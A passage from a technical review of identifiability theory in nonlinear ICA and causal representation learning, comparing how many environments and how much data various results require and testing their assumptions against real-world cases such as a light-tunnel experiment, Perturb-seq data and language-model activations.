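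The rank condition can be checked on the fitted model, whose densities we know. The proof of component-wise identifiability compares two conditionally independent models that fit the data, and it works equally well if the condition holds for the fitted model instead of the true one. If the fitted model satisfies the condition, we only need to assume that the mixing is invertible, which all these theorems assume, and that the true latent variables are conditionally independent. The fit across environments partly tests conditional independence.

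*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* describes the choice as a trade-off that depends on the information available. The two kinds of assumption can also be combined. Volume preservation does not help with a single distribution, but it reduces the number of labels needed when there is an auxiliary variable. The earlier derivation shows one reason. If the true and fitted mixing functions both preserve volume, the determinant of $J_v$ is 1, so its logarithm drops out of the equation for each environment. We then don't need to subtract a baseline, and $2n$ environments can be enough instead of $2n+1$.

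## How much variation is needed, and do real data supply it?

The 2019 theorem requires 21 environments for ten latent variables. If the variables depend on each other, it takes one more environment for each edge of the Markov network. Three papers from 2026 give very different numbers, but each also solves a different problem.

### Knocking variables out

Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove that about $\log d$ environments are enough for $d$ latent variables. They assume linear mixing, $x = Bz$ with independent columns in $B$, and linear effects among the latent variables. Their interventions go further than hard interventions because they not only cut a variable off from its causes but also set its own noise to zero, so the variable is constant in that environment. One environment can intervene on several variables, and researchers needn't know which ones.

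Suppose there are six variables and four such environments. Four environments form six pairs, so we can knock out each variable in a different pair. In any environment, the data vary only along the columns of $B$ for the surviving variables, and the covariance matrix determines the space these columns span. Only the variable knocked out in environments 1 and 2 survives in both 3 and 4, so the spaces for environments 3 and 4 share a single direction, which is that variable's column of $B$. The other five pairs of environments give the other five columns in the same way.

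In general, for any two variables, some environment must knock out the first but not the second, and another must do the opposite. Five environments are enough for ten variables, and 13 are enough for a thousand. With single-target interventions, the number of environments would have to grow in proportion to the number of variables, $d$.

The theorem also needs an environment without interventions and a second setting of the noise variances. The ratio of a variable's noise variances in the two settings must be different for each variable. This variability condition determines the causal graph. If $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the covariance matrices of $z$ in the two settings, these ratios are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2^{-1}$. When they are all different, the eigenvectors show how each noise variable affects the variables in $z$.

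### Choosing an order instead of a function

In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) need only two auxiliary environments and a baseline, however many variables there are. But they observe the causal variables, and the unknowns are the causal graph and each variable's noise term. They write $x = f(s)$, where the noise terms $s$ are independent, $f$ is invertible and the graph has no cycles. The noise distributions change between environments, while $f$ stays the same. One of their examples is a well-known natural experiment in which New Jersey raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not.

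Take two variables with $x_1 \to x_2$, so that $x_2 = f_2(x_1, s_2)$. Subtract the log-density of $x$ in environment $e$ from that in the baseline. The determinant cancels as before, and differentiating with respect to $x_2$ gives

$$D_e = \frac{\partial s_2}{\partial x_2} \cdot \frac{d}{ds_2}\bigl[\log p_0(s_2) - \log p_e(s_2)\bigr].$$

The factor $\partial s_2 / \partial x_2$ is the same in both auxiliary environments, so it cancels in the ratio $D_1/D_2$. This leaves a function of $s_2$ alone, which is independent of $x_1$. If we differentiate with respect to $x_1$ instead, the ratio generally involves both noise terms and is dependent on $x_2$. We can therefore find the direction of causation by testing whether each ratio is independent of the other variable.

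The number of environments needed doesn't grow because the environments only have to single out a causal order, and there are finitely many of those. Once we know the order, Darmois's construction recovers the noise terms without using the environments. For example, the percentile of $x_2$ among data points with the same $x_1$ is a function of $s_2$ alone. In nonlinear ICA this construction gave one false solution among infinitely many, but it gives the true one when the graph has no cycles and we use the right order.

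The theorem also assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes, and it requires every noise term to change in both auxiliary environments. Shifting only the means of Gaussian noise terms is not enough here either, because $D_1$ and $D_2$ are constant when the relation is linear. Montagna and Locatello show that researchers can detect a noise term that doesn't change, but their test uses the causal variables, which we would first have to recover if we observed only pixels.

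### A maximum instead of a minimum

*TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) studies time series whose dynamics drift, for example when a car goes from driving straight to turning. It models the dynamics with $K$ pure mechanisms. Mechanism $k$ is a $d \times d$ matrix $W^{(k)}$ that acts on the previous latent values, and the matrix at each moment is a weighted average of the $K$ matrices. The aim is to recover both the latent variables and the weights over time.

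They require that, for every latent variable, the differences between its row in $W^{(k)}$ and its row in the baseline $W^{(0)}$ are linearly independent. A $d$-dimensional space contains at most $d$ linearly independent vectors, so $K$ can be at most $d+1$. The 2019 theorem instead sets a minimum, because it needs enough difference vectors to span a space. Roughly, each moment gives $d$ equations for $K-1$ unknown weights.

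Meeting the limit is sufficient but not necessary. With eight latent variables and 50 mechanisms, the recovered weights still correlated at 0.93 with the true ones, provided that only five mechanisms were active in a sequence.

Fan and colleagues also argue that the latent variables are identifiable if the matrices are linearly independent. This can't be true in general for Gaussian noise of constant variance, which they use in a simulation of a pole balancing on a cart. As in the earlier time-series case, a model with rotated latent variables and a flexible enough transition function fits just as well, whatever the matrices are. In that simulation, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the cart's position and the pole's angle, so some other restriction must have helped.

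The counts for ten variables are as follows.

| Result | Environments | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Hyvärinen and colleagues, 2019 | At least 21 | Latent variables independent given $u$ |
| Khemakhem and colleagues, order one | 11 | The same, and one non-monotonic statistic per variable |
| Lee and colleagues | 5 with knockouts and a baseline, plus a second noise setting | Linear mixing and linear causal relations |
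| Montagna and Locatello | 3 | Causal variables observed, no cycles |
| Fan and colleagues | At most 11 mechanisms | Labelled training data for each pure mechanism |

### Can we check the condition?

The Assumption of Variability concerns derivatives of $\log p(z \mid u)$, but $z$ is unobserved. We can check the fitted model instead. As we saw, this check would be enough with unlimited data, but it is much less informative with a finite sample.

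Suppose patients at 21 hospitals have exactly the same distribution of ten latent variables, so the true difference vectors are all zero. The 21 samples still differ by chance, so the 20 difference vectors estimated from them will almost certainly be linearly independent. We therefore need to know how far the matrix of estimated vectors is from being singular compared with the sampling error, rather than whether it has full rank.

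Taking derivatives makes that error larger, so a density that fits well can still have useless second derivatives. For example, adding the ripple $0.01 \sin(20z)$ to a log-density changes the density by about 1% at most. But it changes the slope of the log-density by up to 0.2 and the curvature by up to 4, while the log-density of a standard Gaussian has curvature $-1$.

A nearly singular matrix then causes trouble in the fourth step of the proof. Write the linear system as $Ma = 0$, where the rows of $M$ are the difference vectors and $a$ contains the unknowns $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$. An imperfect fit replaces the zeros by small errors $e$, and the best general bound is

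$$\|a\| \le \frac{\|e\|}{\sigma_{\min}},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $M$, a measure of its distance from singularity. If one equation reads $0.01\,\alpha_2 = 0.005$, for instance, $\alpha_2$ is 0.5. This is the value that a 45-degree rotation gives, so an error of 0.005 is enough to hide a complete mixture of two variables.

The same thing happens with samples. If two independent Gaussian variables have variances 1 and 1.01, rotating them by 45 degrees creates a correlation of about 0.005. The standard error of a correlation is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ data points, so we need roughly 160,000 points before the correlation is twice its standard error. With variances 1 and 2, the correlation is one third, and 36 points are enough. Both cases meet the condition for excluding the rotation.

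Fan and colleagues prove a bound of this form for their weights and test it. The error is at most the sum of the noise and an approximation error, divided by the smallest singular value of a matrix whose columns show how each mechanism shifts the expected latent values. As the number of active mechanisms approaches $d+1$, these columns become nearly collinear. With eight latent variables and two active mechanisms, the correlation between true and recovered weights was at least 0.98. With seven active mechanisms, it was between 0.46 and 0.78, depending on how complicated the changes were. The averaged matrix still had a correlation above 0.99 with the true one, so the model had learned the dynamics and failed only to split them into mechanisms.

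Their simulations also show how the latent variables respond to the size of the changes. When they increased the distance between the mechanisms' matrices from 0.1 to 0.7, the average correlation with the true latent variables rose from 0.93 to 0.99. Cutting the data had a larger effect:

| Training sequences per mechanism | Average correlation with true latent variables |
|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.96 |
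| 8,000 | 0.89 |
| 4,000 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.62 |

### How much data does recovery take?

For nonlinear mixing there is no reliable formula. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Jiang, 2026) proposes that the number of data points $N$ must grow like $d/(\epsilon^2 \Delta)$, where $\epsilon$ is one minus the average correlation and $\Delta$ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between any two environments (a measure of how much their distributions differ). The proof doesn't work, because its main inequality contains a term of order $\sqrt{d/N}$, which the next line replaces with $d/N$ without justification.

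The quantity $\Delta$ also doesn't measure the variation needed for identifiability. It is positive for Gaussian variables when only their means change, and no amount of data can identify those variables. The experiments don't show how large $\Delta$ must be either. With 5,000 data points, ten latent variables and the same $\Delta$, the error is 0.10 in one experiment and between 0.53 and 0.65 in another.

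Linear mixing is easier to analyse. For this case, Lee and colleagues prove error bounds for finite samples, assuming that extreme observations are as rare as for a Gaussian. The only earlier bound they know of is by Acartürk and colleagues (2024), who also assume linear mixing without noise but use interventions on one variable at a time. That bound shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

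### A light tunnel with known factors

Simulations provide little evidence about whether real data vary enough, because researchers usually generate the variation themselves. Hyvärinen and colleagues varied the number of time segments from 10 to 300 in their 2019 simulations. This tests whether their method can use additional segments when the statistics change, but the statistics of a real recording aren't guaranteed to change.

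Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a physical experiment in which a light source shines through two rotating polarisers onto a camera. The latent variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers. The experimenters control all five, so they could produce whatever distribution and interventions a method requires. They also built a noise-free simulator of the setup to compare real images with simulated ones. They ran each of three methods from five random starting points.

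The first method, by Buchholz and colleagues (2023), assumes linear causal relations with Gaussian noise and one intervention per variable. It received 10,000 images from each of six environments. On simulated images, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true variables. On real images, the correlation was 0.29, and each run produced a very different causal graph. Gamella and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the light flickers and the sensors add errors, while the method's implementation assumes that the same inputs always produce the same image. They suggest that noise makes it too difficult for the method to detect interventions in the latent space, which it needs to do. The simulator is also a small neural network, so the simulated and real images may differ in other ways.

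A second method compares several simultaneous views of the same scene and extracts what they share. It recovered the three colours from the camera image and a set of light sensors. It failed to recover either angle from the image and an angle sensor, although the sensor measures the angle almost perfectly. The part of the network that processes images had not learned the angles. The same thing happened with simulated images, so noise does not explain the failure.

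Gamella and colleagues conjecture that the problem is how the image encodes the angles. The brightness depends on the difference between the two angles, and only faint reflections at the edge of the image reveal each angle separately. The image does contain enough information to recover both angles, because a network of the same architecture could do so when they trained it on the true angles.

CITRIS, the predecessor of iCITRIS, uses time series with recorded intervention targets. It failed on both real and simulated images. The estimates assigned to each variable explained on average 9% of its variance on the real images and 12% on the simulated ones. Gamella and colleagues did not find out why. They left out a model-selection step from the original CITRIS paper because it requires the true latent values, which nobody would have in practice.

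The failures concern the mixing function, the noise and the training rather than a lack of variation, because Gamella and colleagues designed the variation to suit each method. They first reproduced the original papers' simulations and searched widely over training settings, but they can't rule out that other network designs or more data would have helped. Because they designed the variation, their experiment also can't show whether natural data satisfy the variability condition. In a hospital or a street scene, where there may be no control over the latent variables, a method could face too little variation as well as problems with mixing, noise and training.

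### Single-cell perturbation data

In a Perturb-seq experiment, biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter one or two genes in each cell and then measure the activity of thousands of genes. In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat the label of the altered genes as $u$ and programs, which are groups of genes that work together, as the latent variables. Their main data set has about 284 perturbations and 19,264 genes.

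The model doesn't assume conditional independence, which isn't plausible here because programs regulate each other. It divides the latent variables into a background that no perturbation affects and $m$ responsive variables. The responsive variables form a linear causal graph whose edge strengths depend on $u$, with Gaussian noise whose means and variances also depend on $u$. The theorem identifies each responsive variable up to order, scale and shift, and the background as a block. It requires $2m$ environments besides the reference, with linearly independent changes in the noise parameters. Each responsive variable must also have an environment in which none of its causes affect it.

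By count alone, 284 perturbations could support about 140 responsive variables, or fewer if training uses only the single-gene perturbations. The small size of the changes is a more serious limit. Jiang and colleagues note that perturbations leave most gene activity unchanged, so the difference vectors are short and easily lost in noise. The requirement about causes is also hard to verify, because the labels identify the altered gene but not the program that lost its connections.

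The theorem also assumes that the estimated background is identical in perturbed and unperturbed data. Measuring a cell's gene activity this way destroys the cell, so the method can't compare the same cell before and after a perturbation, which would make the assumption reasonable. Instead, it compares each perturbed cell with a randomly chosen control cell. Two unrelated cells generally have different backgrounds, so an estimate that agrees for every such pair would have to be constant and would contain no information about the background. The theorem requires exact agreement, which training only encourages.

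On simulated data, the responsive variables had an average correlation of 0.86 with the true values, up from 0.81 without the comparison to control cells. Real data have no true values to compare with, so Jiang and colleagues measured prediction error. They trained on single-gene perturbations and predicted the effects of altering two genes at once. The root mean square error was 0.447, against 0.489 for the best of three simple methods and 0.498 to 0.613 for four large pretrained models.

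In a separate genome-wide comparison, a linear model that adds up perturbation effects had slightly lower error than their model (0.442 against 0.449), though the linear model's $R^2$ for individual cells was negative. Because the linear model has no causal latent variables, its low prediction error suggests that such error is weak evidence that a model has found the right ones.

The learned causal graph contains some links that biologists already knew, such as the one from the gene TP73 to CDKN1A, which stops cells from dividing. Jiang and colleagues named each program after the gene whose perturbation affected it most, and they present the graph as a plausibility check. We can't estimate how many of the other links are wrong from a few known ones.

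### Language-model activations

A language model computes a vector, its activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) that it reads. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* treats these vectors as linear mixtures of latent concepts, and the concepts at earlier tokens serve as $u$. Concepts at the same token may depend on each other as long as these dependencies are sparse. This is more realistic than conditional independence because, for example, the concepts for the month and the full date tend to be active together.

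The theory also assumes that the concepts have a smooth, positive density given their past. But once the earlier text is fixed, the activations at the next token depend only on which token it is, so they can take at most as many values as there are tokens in the vocabulary, about 50,000 for this model. A distribution on finitely many points has no density, so the derivatives that define variability don't exist. Conditioning on only part of the past spreads the distribution over more points, but how close this comes to a smooth density is an open question.

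The variability condition also fails because the model is linear, as in the linear time series discussed earlier. The method favors models with fewer and weaker links, and whether it recovers the concepts or mixtures of them that fit equally well depends on this bias.

The linear model was chosen because it scales to many latent variables. On synthetic data with 128 to 1,024 latent variables, the estimated variables had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. The nonlinear method of Li, Shen and colleagues ran out of memory above 200 variables, and iCITRIS could handle no more than 16. These simulations are the only direct test of recovery, and their data satisfy the linear model by construction.

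The real data were activations from Pythia-160m, a small open language model, on 50 million tokens of text. On a standard benchmark, the method scored about as well as two sparse autoencoders, which are networks that describe each activation vector as a combination of a few features. It scored highest on how well an automated procedure could explain its features (0.688, against 0.679 and 0.682 for the autoencoders) and second on reconstructing the activations.

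The researchers tested relations between concepts on text with a known pattern, such as legal documents in which "appeals" precedes "affirmed". Their score was the coefficient of the strongest relevant link divided by the standard deviation of all coefficients. On legal text, their method scored 19.95, and a sparse autoencoder followed by regression scored 0.54. Part of this difference probably comes from the score itself. The method's training penalty pushes most coefficients towards zero, which shrinks the standard deviation and raises the score.

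Most of the examples use 3,072 features for activation vectors of length 768. A linear map from 3,072 numbers to 768 can't be invertible, so the theorem doesn't apply to these examples. It could apply only to the version with 768 features.

### When the assumed structure is wrong

All the theorems so far give exact recovery when their assumptions hold exactly. Li and colleagues ask what can still be recovered when one assumption, about the observations rather than the latent variables, fails by a limited amount. Earlier work on noisy data splits each observation into three blocks, such as three regions of an X-ray, and assumes that the blocks are independent given $z$. In the earlier lung-cancer example, the patient's breathing affects every region, so the regions stay dependent even among patients with the same disease state.

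Without this problem, the argument works by matching eigenvalues to latent states. From the distribution of the observations we can construct an operator, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a matrix, whose eigenvalues are the numbers $p(x_b \mid z)$ for a fixed value of the second block $x_b$. Each latent state $z$ corresponds to an eigenvalue, and if two states share one, we can distinguish them by varying $x_b$. Dependence between the blocks shifts each eigenvalue by at most $\kappa\delta$, where $\delta$ bounds the size of the dependence and $\kappa \ge 1$ is larger the more the first block blurs the latent state. If the shift is less than half the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, we can still match each one to its state. Li and colleagues then recover $z$ exactly, up to an invertible function of the whole vector.

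When the violation is too large for that, they bound the error by

$$\frac{\kappa\delta + \hat\kappa\hat\delta}{c}.$$

The hats mark the same quantities for the fitted model, and $c$ measures how strongly the distribution of $x_b$ responds to changes in $z$. If the second region of the X-ray hardly changes with the disease, $c$ is small, and because it is again a divisor, even a slight dependence between the regions can lead to a large error.

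If $z$ varies continuously and $p(x_b \mid z)$ varies with it, the eigenvalues fill an interval. There is then no gap between neighbours, so any violation is too large for the exact result to apply. Continuous latent variables, such as those in the rest of this theory, therefore require the approximate bound.

Neither result separates the latent variables from each other. To separate them, Li and colleagues start from exact recovery and add assumptions of independence and sparse influences on the observations. They leave the approximate version of this step to future work.

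Their theorems also don't cover latent variables that remain slightly dependent given $u$ when the model assumes independence. In the linear system, each dependent pair adds a term proportional to the change in its cross-derivative, and this term acts like the error $e$. This suggests that if the model still fits almost perfectly, the mixing is at most about the size of that change divided by $\sigma_{\min}$. A slight change in dependence would then cause little mixing when the environments differ strongly, but could mix the variables completely when the environments hardly differ.
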